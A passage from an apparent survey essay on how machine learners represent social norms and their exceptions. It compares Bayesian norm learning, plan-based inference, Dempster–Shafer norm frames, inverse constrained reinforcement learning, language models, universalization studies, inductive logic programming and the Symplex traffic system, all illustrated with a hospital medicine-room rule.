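The norm the learner missed is more relevant to excuses. Farmers had to pay the cleaner in apples, but they often failed because they had to chase the cleaner to hand them over. After 300 steps, the learner's average confidence in this obligation was only 0.4. It had counted the failures as evidence against the obligation, even though the farmers were trying to meet it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say that a better learner should distinguish unintentional failure from the absence of a norm. Their learner cannot record this difference because it stores one number for each rule, and an excused violation lowers that number like any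 other.

In another experiment, agents died and newcomers without norms replaced them. A ban on eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. The obligations were not passed on reliably even with a lifespan of 600 steps, partly because they depended on roles, so a newcomer had only one other agent in its role to learn from. The agents also drew a new sample of norms to follow every ten steps, and often dropped a long task halfway through. An exception for one role would give newcomers just as little to observe.

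Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that their agents learn norms and then comply with them, while people also decide when following a norm makes sense and whether someone is applying it fairly. They think people can do this by reasoning about what norms are for. They suggest that future agents should rely on learned rules in familiar situations, adjust them in new ones, and agree on new norms when this is worth the effort.

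These agents don't store a norm's purpose. A group of three learners that started without any norms still settled on some, and one of the most common was a ban on moving while facing east. An agent that gives a ban a probability of 0.97 can be fairly sure that the ban exists, but it can't use that number to decide whether to excuse a father whose toddler has wandered in among the drugs.

### Norms read off other people's plans

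Oren and Meneguzzi's method compares what agents do with what they could have done. The learner has a library of plans that all the agents share, in which large tasks break down into smaller ones. It infers an agent's plan and goal from the agent's actions, then generates every other plan that would reach the same goal. The learner records a possible prohibition if agents keep avoiding something that the alternatives include, and a possible obligation if they always do something.

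The stored norm has three parts: a label ("obligatory" or "forbidden"), a task that sets the context, and the act or state in question. For example, one norm forbids being in London while travelling from one place to another. A traveller who flies from Aberdeen to Paris via London violates it, but someone who goes to London for another reason does not.

Suppose the medicine room has a second door and offers a short cut to the lifts. Visitors who take the long way round give the learner evidence of a ban. Without the short cut, their staying out would not be evidence, because going in would not have served their goal. A nurse who goes in to fetch drugs does not weaken the ban, because she is doing a different task, so the learner can store her exception in the context.

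The system would record the nurses' exception as a possible obligation to enter, because entering is the only way to fetch the drugs and every nurse with that task goes in. Oren and Meneguzzi recognise that agents may seem obliged to do something only because their plan library gives them no choice, and they intend to look into filtering out such cases. Even with a filter, the system could not store a permission. It also could not store the exception for an invited visitor who takes the short cut with a nurse's consent, because he has the same task as every other visitor.

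In the basic version, seeing this invited visitor would make the learner drop the ban permanently. The learner assumes that nobody violates norms, so it concludes that an action is not forbidden in a context once one person does it there, and not obligatory once one person omits it. An extended version counts the occasions that fit each candidate norm and the occasions that don't, and accepts the norm if the ratio of the first count to the second passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10. If 95 visitors avoid the short cut and 5 take it, the ratio is 19 and the learner keeps the ban, but if 80 avoid it and 20 take it, the ratio is 4 and the learner drops the ban. Whether the visitors who took the short cut had an invitation makes no difference in either case.

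When an obligation and a prohibition with the same context and content both pass their thresholds, the program deletes both. Sceptical defeasible logic treats unranked conflicts similarly, but it keeps both rules and withholds only the conclusion.

Oren and Meneguzzi say that their norms do not capture contrary-to-duty obligations, such as a duty to pay for damage. The context of a norm has to be a task, and "having gone in without permission" is not a task. They hope to allow richer contexts. There is also little evidence that the method works. In unpublished work, they had a new agent watch drivers on a simulated road network. The agent identified the norms when every driver complied, but it also found many false obligations when it had seen only a few journeys. That test used a version without contexts, so it does not show how well a learner can pick up the part of a norm that might hold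 an exception.

### Norms taught in sentences

An agent can also learn norms by being told them. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, describe a program that turns sentences such as "You should not eat in the library" into "norm frames". Each frame has slots for a behaviour, a context, an evaluation (obligatory, optional or impermissible) and a prevalence (from "never" to "continuously"). "People often do X" fills the prevalence slot and "you should not do X" fills the evaluation slot. The program can therefore learn that stealing sometimes happens and is also wrong, whereas a learner that only watches what people do has no such separation between prevalence and evaluation.

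Speakers disagree, so there is evidence for and against each evaluation. Olson and Forbus combine this evidence using Dempster–Shafer theory, which is related to probability theory but allows some weight to remain uncommitted. Each sentence assigns a weight of 0.9 to one answer and 0.1 to "any of the three". To combine two sentences, the program multiplies their weights, discards contradictory combinations, and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

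Suppose one person says, "Do not enter the medicine room", and another says, "You may enter the medicine room." The program discards the contradictory combination, which has a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This leaves 0.09 for "impermissible", 0.09 for "optional" and 0.01 for "any of the three", which rescale to about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.05. Belief in an answer is the weight committed to it, and plausibility adds any other weight that does not contradict it. For both "impermissible" and "optional", belief is about 0.47 and plausibility about 0.53. By default, the program accepts an answer only if the midpoint between the two is at least 0.9, so it accepts neither.

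But the second speaker may have been talking to a nurse, in which case the two speakers agree. The program treats a rule and its exception as conflicting testimony because the context slot holds a kind of place, such as a bus or a library, and cannot hold a condition such as "if you are a nurse". It can store an exception only when the exception depends on location. In other respects, the frames hold more than the rule lists above. The program records "you may" as an explicit permission and keeps each sentence as a separate piece of evidence, with details such as who said it. Someone could later see that the permission came from a ward sister addressing her staff.

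Olson and Forbus tested the program on 100 sentences that expressed norms and 135 that didn't. It found a norm in all 100 and wrongly found a norm in four of the 135. After training, it correctly answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. The questions came from the training sentences, so the result shows that the program stores and retrieves what people tell it, but not what it would do in a case that nobody mentioned.

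*A Formal Theory of Norms*, a doctoral dissertation (Olson, 2025), makes more allowance for exceptions. In its corrected version of the calculus, a speaker's later statements override earlier ones, and each statement the agent stores can have a condition, which can be any logical formula. If a ward sister says that nobody may enter and later says that people may enter if they are nurses, the agent infers that she still wants visitors to stay out. This depends on her stating the condition. If she simply tells a nurse, "You may go in," and the agent records this without a condition, the ban disappears for everyone.

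The order of statements matters only when they come from one person. To learn what a whole population believes, Olson combines testimony so that its order does not affect the result. If one nurse announces the ban and another later says, "You may go in," the agent treats this as a disagreement among staff rather than letting the later remark override the earlier one. That seems right for two people with equal standing, but a hospital also has people whose job is to grant exceptions to rules that others announce.

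Olson also worries that an agent that believes its neighbours will pick up their mistakes. The proposed safeguard is a small set of hand-written moral axioms, such as "harming is impermissible". The agent adopts other people's norms only where it cannot derive one from the axioms. An agent that knows drunk driving causes harm will therefore reject it, even if its neighbours think it is fine. This is a kind of superiority relation, although it ranks sources of norms rather than individual rules. Olson admits that the axiom about harm is too simple, because a surgeon may operate on a willing patient. Consent again creates an exception, this time to a rule that was supposed to be basic. Olson suggests that the theory may be better at producing reasons for and against an action, with a person making the final judgement.

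### A penalty recovered from demonstrations

Engineers who train robots and driverless cars often have recordings of skilled people at work but no list of the rules those people follow. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* is a family of methods for recovering the rules as a numerical penalty. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, begin with the ordinary, forward problem, in which the rules are known. An agent looks for a policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each state, that solves

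maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] + (1/α) H(π)

subject to E[ Σ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ εᵢ for every i

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s at time t, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. H(π) measures how random the policy π is, and α controls how much that randomness counts. Some randomness helps the model fit people, who do not always choose the best action. Each cᵢ is a cost function that represents one constraint, and εᵢ is the upper limit on its expected total.

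The inverse problem is to infer the costs from demonstrations. Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent crossing a grid. With no constraints, it takes the straight path. The expert took a detour, so the learner marks part of the straight path as forbidden and plans again. If the new path crosses squares that the expert avoided, it marks some of those too, and continues until its path matches the expert's.

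The learner ends up storing the function c(s, a), and an exception can be a region where this function is low. If the state s includes whether a person is a nurse and whether a patient has collapsed, the cost of entering can be 1 for an ordinary visitor and 0 for a nurse or a rescuer. Liu and colleagues give the example of merging on a motorway, where the safe distance between cars is shorter in slow, heavy traffic and longer in bad weather. A cost function can represent many such conditions without anyone writing them as separate rules. But it doesn't distinguish between an action the hospital has expressly permitted and one it has no rule about, because both can have a cost of 0.

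Raising the limit ε also leaves room for exceptions, but it only restricts how often the agent breaks the rule, whatever the reason. When ε is as low as possible, usually 0, the constraint is hard and the agent must never incur the cost. A larger ε gives a soft constraint, which allows some violations as long as the average cost stays within the limit. Suppose that entering the room costs 1, ε is 0.05, and we ignore discounting. An agent could then go in on one visit out of twenty. If a rescue has a large reward, the agent will use its allowance for rescues, which is what we want. If there are no emergencies, however, it can use the same allowance for a short cut.

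Liu and colleagues show that a constraint can also act as a price. With a single constraint, the agent in effect maximises r − λc, where λ is the price per unit of cost, so a ban resembles a library fine. Some versions use a function that assigns a cost to a whole sequence of actions instead of adding up the cost of each step. Such a function could assign a lower cost to entering and reporting it than to entering and keeping quiet. It would come close to representing the duty to report, but only as the lower-cost option.

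The method makes two assumptions that matter in the hospital example. First, the learner must already know what people want, because many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour. A visitor may walk past the door because of the ban or because he has no interest in the drugs. Second, the demonstrators must obey the constraints. If the recordings include the thief, the learner has to find a cost function under which his visit was acceptable, so it may learn an exception for thieves.

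### A model that completes patterns

All of these methods need someone to choose the features, plans or sentence forms in advance. Large language models learn to predict how a text continues, with much less of this structure. *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) proposes that people also decide how to behave by completing patterns. On this account, someone who is unsure how to act in effect asks what a person like them does in a situation like this, and answers from past experience.

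Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can put into words, from implicit norms, which people follow without being able to state them exactly. "No visitors in the medicine room" is an explicit norm, while the norm for how close to stand to a stranger in a lift is largely implicit. Few people could say when it is acceptable to stand closer.

The distinction suggests two places where a language model could hold an exception. An explicit exception can be in the text the model receives, such as a copy of the hospital's rules that includes "except for nurses". An implicit one would have to be in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and would show up only as a difference between predictions. The model might favour "walked past" after "A visitor came to the medicine room and", but "went in" after "A nurse came to the medicine room and", without anyone having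 to list uniforms as a relevant feature. A toddler among open boxes of pills could change the prediction too, if the training text contains enough about toddlers and pills. The hospital's rule base lacked this kind of background knowledge.

The same flexibility makes it hard to tell what the model has learned. If a porter slips into the room every day, "the porter went in" becomes a likely continuation, whether or not he is allowed in. Text often includes people's objections as well as their actions, so a model could also learn to predict that the ward sister will complain. But unlike a norm frame, the model has no separate slots for what is common and what is required, and no line that an auditor could find and correct.

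Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan similarly distinguish practices or rituals, which an agent may learn best as habits, from norms that are more like abstract rules. They argue that without a symbolic, language-like structure, norms would be hard to combine, apply to new situations, communicate and argue about. To use both kinds of representation, they suggest that a language model could judge whether behaviour complies with a norm written in ordinary language, translate legal documents into formal rules, or supply the starting probabilities for a rule learner. Those starting probabilities might help with the list of 68 candidates, because a model trained on text about hospitals could propose "unless you are a nurse" before the learner has observed any nurses.

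The table compares these representations with the defeasible rule base. The entries for the learned systems describe what each one can represent, whether or not it learns the right content in training.

| What the agent stores | Conditions | Priorities | Permissions | Violations | Duties after a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defeasible rule base | Any that someone writes down | A stated ranking of rules | Explicit, or by absence of a ban | Follow from a ban and a fact that conflicts with it | Yes, as separate rules |
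| Probabilities over candidate rules | Features on the designer's list, such as role or ownership | None; costs and rewards offset each other | Only by absence of a ban | Lower the probability of the norm | None for the violator; one candidate tells others to sanction |
| Norms read off plans | The task the agent is doing | None; the program deletes both sides of a conflict | Only by absence of a ban | Delete the norm, or count against it | None |
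| Norm frames taught in sentences | A kind of place | None; evidence for each answer competes | Explicit, as "optional" | No record of single cases, only of how common the act is | None |
| Penalty function | Any feature of the state | None; penalties trade off against rewards | A cost of 0, the same as having no rule | Assumed absent from the demonstrations | Only as a lower cost for violations followed by a remedy |
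| Pattern-completing model | Anything in the text it receives | None stored separately; may be stated in the text | Stated in the text, or implied by what the model predicts | No separate record; may affect what the model predicts | Stated in the text, or implied by what the model predicts |

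## Can an exception be learned from cases where the rule was simply followed?

Suppose a program is learning from examples whether the rule at the door of the medicine room is "never enter" or "never enter except in an emergency". It sees hundreds of cases in which a visitor reads the sign and walks on before it sees anything else. When there is no emergency, both rules forbid entry, so however many of these cases the program sees, it has no reason to favour one rule over the other.

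### What ordinary cases leave open

Bayes' rule makes this exact. We update the odds on one rule over another by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the new case under the first rule divided by its probability under the second. In a made-up example, the learner starts with odds of 1 to 9 on the rule with the exception, a probability of 10%. It assumes that 1% of people go in despite a ban. In an emergency, it expects 90% to go in if there is an exception, and still only 1% if there isn't.

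| What the learner sees | Probability under "never enter" | Probability under "never enter except in an emergency" | Odds on the exception afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No emergency, person walks past | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 to 9 |
| No emergency, person goes in | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 to 9 |
| Emergency, person goes in | 0.01 | 0.9 | 10 to 1 |
| Emergency, person stays out | 0.99 | 0.1 | About 1 to 89 |

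Without an emergency, the likelihood ratio between the two rules is always 1, so even a thousand such cases leave the learner with the odds it started with. Watching sanctions in these cases doesn't help either, because under both rules a nurse would tell off a visitor who went in on a quiet afternoon.

The learner therefore has to wait for an emergency. If emergencies make up 0.2% of cases, the probability that 1,000 observations contain none is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5%. The learner would need about 1,500 observations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. When an emergency does happen and someone goes in, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.01, or 90, and the odds on the exception rise from 1:9 to 10:1.

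This jump depends on people respecting an absolute ban even in an emergency, and many would not. If 60% of people would run in to help even under the ban, the ratio is only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and the odds rise to 1 to 6. Someone entering in an emergency would then be nearly as good a sign of a justified violation as of an exception.

The learner also has to work out which exception it has seen. Suppose the rescuer went in on a Tuesday while an alarm was sounding. "Except on Tuesdays" and "except when an alarm is sounding" could predict her entry as well as "except in an emergency" does. If so, her entry raises the odds on each by the same factor of 90. Ordinary cases help somewhat, because people who walk past on other Tuesdays are evidence against the Tuesday exception. But they can't help the learner choose between the alarm and the emergency if neither ever occurs in an ordinary case.

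### When an exception looks like noise

A learner can connect the rescuer's entry with the emergency only if its data record the emergency. Suppose a camera logs only whether each person went in. A learner that has no concept of an emergency cannot state a rule with an exception for emergencies. It already predicts about ten entries in every 1,000 cases, so it treats the rescuer's entry as noise, one of the few cases that don't fit the rule.

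Giving this learner the second rule as a candidate would hardly help if it still couldn't detect emergencies. Under that rule, the overall rate of entry is 0.998 × 0.01 + 0.002 × 0.9, or about 1.18%, compared with 1% under an absolute ban. Over 1,000 cases, the difference is about two entries, which is less than the normal chance variation. The rescuer's entry now multiplies the odds of the second rule by 1.18 instead of 90, raising them from 1:9 to about 1:7.6. With far more data, the learner could detect the higher rate, but it still couldn't tell which people were allowed in.

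Engineers often remove noise from training data, which is risky if some of that noise consists of exceptions. Daelemans, van den Bosch and Zavrel tested this practice in their 1998 paper *Forgetting Exceptions is Harmful in Language Learning*. Their program stored every training example and classified a new one by finding the most similar examples in memory. They gave it four language tasks, including working out how to pronounce a written word and deciding whether "with a fork" goes with "eats" or "pizza" in "he eats pizza with a fork".

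They then scored how typical each stored example was by dividing its average similarity to examples with the same label by its average similarity to examples with different labels. When they deleted the least typical 1% of examples, accuracy fell significantly on three of the four tasks, and deleting 5% lowered it on the fourth. Deleting the most typical examples also lowered accuracy on two of the tasks.

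Daelemans and colleagues explain the result by saying that exceptions in language tend to come in "pockets", or small groups of similar cases. Loan words such as "czech", for example, have unusual relations between spelling and sound. An example from a pocket can help with the others, so deleting it does harm. But the least typical examples also included mistakes, such as words that annotators had labelled inconsistently, and none of the methods they tried could reliably separate the mistakes from the useful exceptions.

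Emergencies at the medicine room may also form a cluster, since a collapsed patient and a fire have more in common with each other than with an ordinary visit. A designer who cleans the log by deleting rare entries could remove all the emergencies along with the thefts.

### Networks that learn a rule and its exceptions

Neural networks can also apply a rule to cases that are exceptions in their training data. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, tracked this during training. They built an artificial language of commands for editing strings of letters, and gave four pairs of commands a new meaning when used together. For example, "echo remove_first A, B C" would normally mean "drop the first string, then repeat the last letter of what remains", which gives B C C, but the training data gave the answer as A B C.

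Each of these exceptions appeared 0.1% as often as the less common command in its pair. During training, the share of exceptions to which the model gave the rule's answer peaked at 88% for a Transformer (the design most language models use), 79% for a convolutional network, and 68% for an LSTM (an older design that reads its input one item at a time). The Transformer and the convolutional network then gradually learned the exceptions, while the LSTM often stopped applying the rule without finding the right answer.

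The frequency of the exceptions made a large difference. At 0.5%, the networks hardly overgeneralised. At 0.01%, the Transformer and the LSTM were still applying the rule to the exceptions when training finished. Hupkes and colleagues warn against treating these results as general facts about the three designs, because they did not test how changing each network's settings would affect the results.

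A network could learn its exceptions and become worse at the rule. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, study this trade-off in a problem simple enough to analyse mathematically. Each training example is a list of random numbers, x, with a label y of +1 or −1. Most labels follow a rule with hidden weights w, and the rest are "facts" that a coin toss decides:

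y = sign(w · x), with probability 1 − ε

y = +1 or −1 at random, with probability ε

The learner sees the examples and their labels, but not the weights or which labels are facts. It must apply the rule to new examples and recall the label of every fact.

Farné and colleagues conclude that the facts are simply noise in the training data. The learner sees the same data it would see if someone had mistakenly flipped a fraction ε/2 of the rule's labels. The facts differ from noise only because the researchers test whether the learner remembers them. Similarly, a learner given only a log of entries cannot tell that the rescuer's visit is worth remembering and the thief's is not.

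A linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, cannot achieve low error on both the rule and the facts. No setting of its regularisation, a penalty on large weights that discourages a model from fitting every detail, solves this. Kernel methods, which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples, can do both more easily because one part of the similarity function captures the rule while another can fit individual labels.

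For the square loss, a standard measure of error, Farné and colleagues derive the balance between these parts that lets a kernel method recall every fact while learning the rule as well as any kernel method can. The more facts there are, the more the balance has to favour memorisation. In one of their settings, a tenth of the labels are random and there are two rule-following examples for each number in the input. A kernel with the right balance gets 20.8% of new cases wrong, compared with 20.1% for the best possible learner.

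This gap matters more as the data grow. With a lot of data, the best possible learner halves its error when the data double, but a kernel method with square loss needs four times as much data to halve its error.

Networks that learn their own features may avoid more of the trade-off. Farné and colleagues trained networks on 6,144 photographs, in which cats and dogs had the correct labels and 1,228 cars had random ones. They then refitted only the last layer of each network, using different amounts of regularisation. At the setting where a four-layer network was best at telling new cats from dogs, it still recalled the label of every car. A two-layer network still had to give up some recall. The experiment doesn't show how training produces this result or whether the extra layers are responsible.

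Learning an exception can also disrupt what a learner infers about related cases. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) studies this with rankings. For example, a learner might see that each of nine sports teams beats the next, from team 1 down to team 9, but also see one upset, team 6 beating team 4. It should remember the upset and still infer that team 1 beats team 3 and that team 3 beats team 7.

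Cheng and Lippl prove that a broad family of kernel models gives each team j a rank r_j and predicts a match between teams j and k as follows:

f(j, k) = r_j − r_k, for a pair that was not in the training data

f(j, k) = m·y + (1 − m)(r_j − r_k), for a pair that was

A positive f means that team j wins. The result in the training data is y, either +1 or −1, and m, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the model relies on memory. m is higher when the model represents a pair of teams as a single unit, and lower when regularisation is strong. If the model represents the two teams entirely separately, m is 0 and the model cannot store the upset. A model that represents only whole pairs can memorise every result but cannot infer anything about new ones.

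Between these extremes, the model can store the upset in its memory term, but the upset usually also distorts the ranks, pushing team 6 above team 4. This lowers the ranks of the teams above them and raises the ranks of the teams below. If the distortion is large enough, the model predicts that team 7 beats team 3, a kind of mistake it never makes when there is no exception. Regularisation makes these mistakes more likely, although it usually helps models handle new cases. With regularisation, the model can even reproduce the upset correctly but get nearby ordinary results wrong, such as team 4's win over team 5.

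Cheng and Lippl further trained four small language models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.5 families on results between sports teams and between poker hands, and found similar errors. The models generally did better than chance on new pairs within the top or bottom group. On pairs from different groups, and on the matches among teams 4, 5 and 6, some models did well and others scored below 50%.

Kernel models simplify how networks learn, as Cheng and Lippl acknowledge, and rankings are not norms. But if norms work similarly, teaching a program that one porter may enter the medicine room could change its verdicts on other people. A designer who adds an exception should also retest the program on ordinary cases that resemble the exception.

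### Arbitrary and principled exceptions

The exceptions in these three network studies are arbitrary. No one could predict them from the commands, the cars or team 6, so a learner has to see each one and store it. A network that has memorised the labels of 1,228 cars can only guess the label of the next. Norms can have arbitrary exceptions too. A hospital might let one supplier's driver into the medicine room because a former manager agreed to it years ago, and a new guard could not work this out from the rule.

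Other exceptions are principled, meaning they follow from the rule's purpose. Suppose the hospital bans entry to keep drugs away from people who might steal them or come to harm. The father who runs in after his toddler is then serving the ban's purpose. A guard who understands this can let him in without having seen a similar case. A guard who doesn't know the purpose sees the father's exception as just as arbitrary as the driver's.

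In Bayesian terms, knowing the purpose changes the learner's starting odds. A learner that thinks the ban is about drug safety might start with even odds on an emergency exception instead of 1 to 9. Since ordinary cases don't change the odds, the starting odds may decide what the learner does in its first emergency.

The pockets that Daelemans and colleagues describe are somewhere in between. No principle tells a reader of English how to pronounce "czech", but someone who has met a few loan words may do better with the next. A learner could treat emergencies the same way, by noticing that a new case resembles earlier ones in which people went in. If it has seen the case of a collapsed patient, it might get a fire right. It is less likely to get the toddler right, because his visit resembles neither case until one thinks about what he might swallow.

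### How people judge a new case

People often make exceptions to a rule for reasons nobody has taught them. Awad, Levine and colleagues studied this with the rule against cutting in line. In a deli, a customer who drops his soup spoon can probably ask for another without queueing, and one who wants tap water can usually do the same. A customer who wants to buy another soda probably can't, even if serving him would take no longer than pouring the water.

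*When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) used 25 scenarios about cutting in line, set in a deli, at an airport and outside a bathroom. The study recruited 407 people online and analysed the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read the scenarios for one of the three places and said whether cutting was acceptable. Participants also estimated how much better or worse off cutting would leave various people, including the person who cut and those at the front, middle and back of the line.

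The share of people who approved of cutting varied by degrees from one scenario to another. If people had simply applied the rule "don't cut", they would have rejected every case. If they had used a rule with one exception, such as "you may cut if you aren't asking for the main service", they would have unanimously accepted some cases and rejected the others. A learner that tries to match these judgments should therefore predict what share of people would approve, because many cases have no single verdict to learn.

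The judgments tracked answers to one question more closely than the others, which was how much better or worse off people would be if everyone in this situation cut in line. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning universalization. The queue would hardly slow down if everyone who dropped a spoon went straight to the cashier, but there would be no queue if everyone who wanted to buy a soda did the same.

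Awad and colleagues found a correlation, so their result doesn't show that people reached their judgments by asking this question. The same people made both the judgments and the estimates, and someone who already thinks an act is wrong may expect worse results from it. Asking for the estimates before the judgments made no detectable difference in any of the 25 scenarios.

*When to Make Exceptions* (2022) describes a later queue study with 403 participants, which added a classroom to the three places. The researchers varied how long the person would delay the line, how badly off they would be if they had to wait, and whether cutting in would defeat the function of the line. For the last of these, they considered whether the person had already waited and received what they had waited for. For example, one customer had bought an apple that turned out to be rotten. He had already waited his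 turn, so letting him exchange it would not give him the unfair advantage that a new customer would get by going first.

*The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) provided earlier evidence for universalization. In its fishing-village example, participants learned what would happen if various numbers of people used a new fishing hook, including that the fish population would collapse once seven people used it. In everyday life, people would have to imagine these consequences for themselves.

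Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, tested whether people do this without prompting. They made short videos of a game in which eight characters queue to collect water and carry it back to their buckets. In each of 39 maps, one character leaves the line and heads straight for the water. The maps differed in the number of water sources and in how much room the characters had to reach them. Forty-nine people judged whether leaving the line was morally acceptable, and another 50 judged whether it could be universalized.

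To predict the moral judgments, Kwon and colleagues simulated what would happen if every character felt free to leave the line. Each character plans the shortest path to its goal, treating the others as obstacles, and plans again at every step. Like the agents in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's model, the characters favour better actions but sometimes take worse ones. Kwon and colleagues kept this randomness very low, just enough to stop the characters from getting stuck. They ran five simulations for each map and measured the results for everyone. Separately, they measured the actual effects of one character leaving the line, including total time saved, harm to others and inequality.

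Judging an act by its actual outcomes can give a different answer from judging it by what would happen if everyone did it. In one map, the water lies at the end of a narrow path that characters enter two at a time. One character goes to the front and slips in behind the first two. This saves time overall, makes the finishing times more equal and does little harm, but participants judged it wrong. If everyone headed straight for the path, they would block each other and all do badly. Across the maps, Kwon and colleagues found that universalization played an important part in people's judgments, along with the actual outcomes.

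It is less clear how people do this in their heads. *How do People Universalize?* builds on the water game by comparing accounts that range from quick rules of thumb to a more exhaustive search through what everyone might do. People who follow the rules of a queue every day have probably never seen a queue without rules, so they need some shortcut for imagining one.

These experiments concern a single rule, and participants judge only whether breaking it is acceptable. A participant who says yes might see the dropped spoon as an exception to the rule or as a justification for breaking it, so a learner cannot infer from the answers whether the customer owes the others in the queue an apology.

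### What a learner would need to know

Awad and colleagues argue that neither hand-written rules nor learning from examples is enough. Rules fail when they are too general for an unusual case, and learners fail when an exception looks very different from anything in their training data. Awad and colleagues propose a diagram called a SEP-net, which separates the facts of a scenario, a person's estimates of its effects, and the resulting preference about whether to allow the act. A program could then follow the rule in routine cases and reason through the effects in unusual ones. But someone has to supply the variables or find a way for the program to learn them.

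To run the simulations in the water game, Kwon and colleagues had to give their program a map, each character's goal, and a planner that could work out what the characters would do without the queue. They also had to choose how to measure whether the result was good. Video of a real queue contains none of this information, so even if it shows thousands of people waiting their turn, it doesn't show what they would do if they didn't have to wait.

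With this knowledge, a learner could distinguish the visitor with a paper cut from the one whose friend has collapsed, which Bench-Capon and Modgil's ranking of values could not do. If everyone with a small cut felt free to go in, visitors would come and go all day, and the staff would lose track of the drugs. There would be perhaps a few extra entries a year if everyone who saw a person collapse inside felt free to help.

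The answer depends on how the learner describes the case. It would be fine if everyone who saw a collapsed patient went in, but if everyone who claimed to have seen one could go in, thieves would soon learn to make that claim. The guard at the door may have no evidence except the claim. A hospital could therefore have a good reason to refuse an exception that seems to follow from the purpose of its rule, and a learner would need to know what the guard can check.

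The learner also has to find out the rule's purpose, which ordinary cases may not reveal. A hospital could ban visitors from the medicine room to prevent theft or to keep its supplies sterile, and either purpose would explain why visitors walk past. An exception for visitors who come in with a nurse would fit only the first purpose, because a nurse can stop a visitor stealing but can't stop him carrying germs. Even if the learner has never seen such a visitor, it may find evidence of the purpose elsewhere. Locked cupboards and a register of tablets suggest that the hospital is worried about theft, while shoe covers by the door suggest that it is worried about germs.

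## Can a learning agent acquire or obey explicit exceptions?

A guard who knows a rule's purpose can work out an exception that nobody taught him, but programs seldom include that information. A hospital can still make exceptions easier for a program to handle by keeping its rules explicit. A program could learn rules from examples and write them out, including each "unless", so that staff can read and correct them. Or staff could write the rules and train an agent to pursue its goals while obeying them.

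### Learning a rule that contains "not"

Inductive logic programming is a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules. The learner receives examples, background facts and a list of terms it may use. It then looks for rules that, together with the facts, give the right answer for every example. Corapi, Russo and colleagues (2011), in *Normative Design using Inductive Learning*, illustrate this with three animals. If a and b fly, c does not, and we know only that a and b are birds, the learner can propose this rule:

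fly(X) ← bird(X)

In words, X flies if X is a bird. Suppose we then find out that c is also a bird, but a penguin. The rule now gets c wrong, and the learner can repair it by adding one condition:

fly(X) ← bird(X), not penguin(X)

The condition "not penguin(X)" expresses the exception. It holds whenever the program cannot show that X is a penguin, so a bird we know nothing else about counts as a flier.

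Corapi and colleagues used this method to help designers correct the rules of online institutions. In their example, members of a file-sharing network must share part of a file between downloads, but VIP members are exempt. The designer's draft left out the exemption. To correct it, the designer supplied a test case with six downloads and the verdicts the rules should give on five of them. Alice and Charlie each download twice without sharing in between, which should be a violation for Alice but not for Charlie, who is a VIP.

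The program first adds an "unless there is an exception" condition to every draft rule and leaves "exception" undefined. It then searches for definitions that produce the right verdicts. It can also delete conditions and write new rules, but it makes as few changes as possible. Here it added "not isVIP(X)" to the rule that withdraws a member's permission after a download.

On its first attempt, the program found the VIP exception but also loosened another rule so much that violations appeared at every step. The test case allowed this because the designer had ruled out only particular violations. After the designer ruled out the others, the program's second attempt kept the exception, corrected a typing error in the draft and added a missing rule about misuse. This took 23 seconds.

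The learner picked up the exception from a single VIP, while the Bayesian learner at the medicine room had to wait for a rare emergency. But the designer had chosen a case where the exception mattered, given the correct verdict, and recorded that Charlie was a VIP. An observer at the hospital door gets none of this help. The method also has to fit every example, so a single wrong label could teach it an exception for thieves. Corapi and colleagues leave for future work a way for designers to mark some examples as less certain than others.

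As with Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's candidate norms, the learner can find an exception only if the designer has listed the terms for it, here "isVIP". A longer list makes the search slower. Corapi and colleagues can guarantee convergence on the intended rules only in an ideal case, where the designer supplies a complete set of test cases and the permitted terms can express those rules.

### Symplex and the pothole

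Deane and Ray (2025), in *Symplex*, reduce the need for labelled cases by learning from recordings of expert behaviour. Their system combines a rule learner with an agent that learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, a method called reinforcement learning. They tested it in a traffic simulator, where it works in a loop:

1. The agent learns a policy for reaching its destination.
2. The system finds an action that this policy rates as best but that the experts never took, and marks it as invalid.
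3. A rule learner called ACUITY generalises from the marked actions to a logical rule.
4. The system subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward for every action the rule covers, and the agent updates its policy.

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning uses a similar loop, but it usually produces a cost function that people cannot easily read. Symplex produced readable rules, including this one:

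invalid(A) ← at(A, B, C), go(A, D), move(B, C, D, E, F), ¬onRoad(E, F)

This rule requires the car to stay on the road. A choice A is invalid if heading in direction D takes the car from position (B, C) to a position (E, F) that is not on the road. A similar rule forbids entering a junction on a red light.

Deane and Ray then gave the system recordings from a larger map, where a pothole blocked the road. An absolute ban on leaving the road would have left the car stuck. Symplex kept the road rule and learned another:

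invalid(A) ← at(A, B, C), beforePothole(B, C, D), not(go(A, D))

Deane and Ray do not define D here, but the rule makes sense only if D is the direction that leads around the pothole. A car that reaches the pothole and goes in any other direction receives a penalty. Newer rules carry larger penalties than older ones, so the car leaves the road, drives around the hole and returns.

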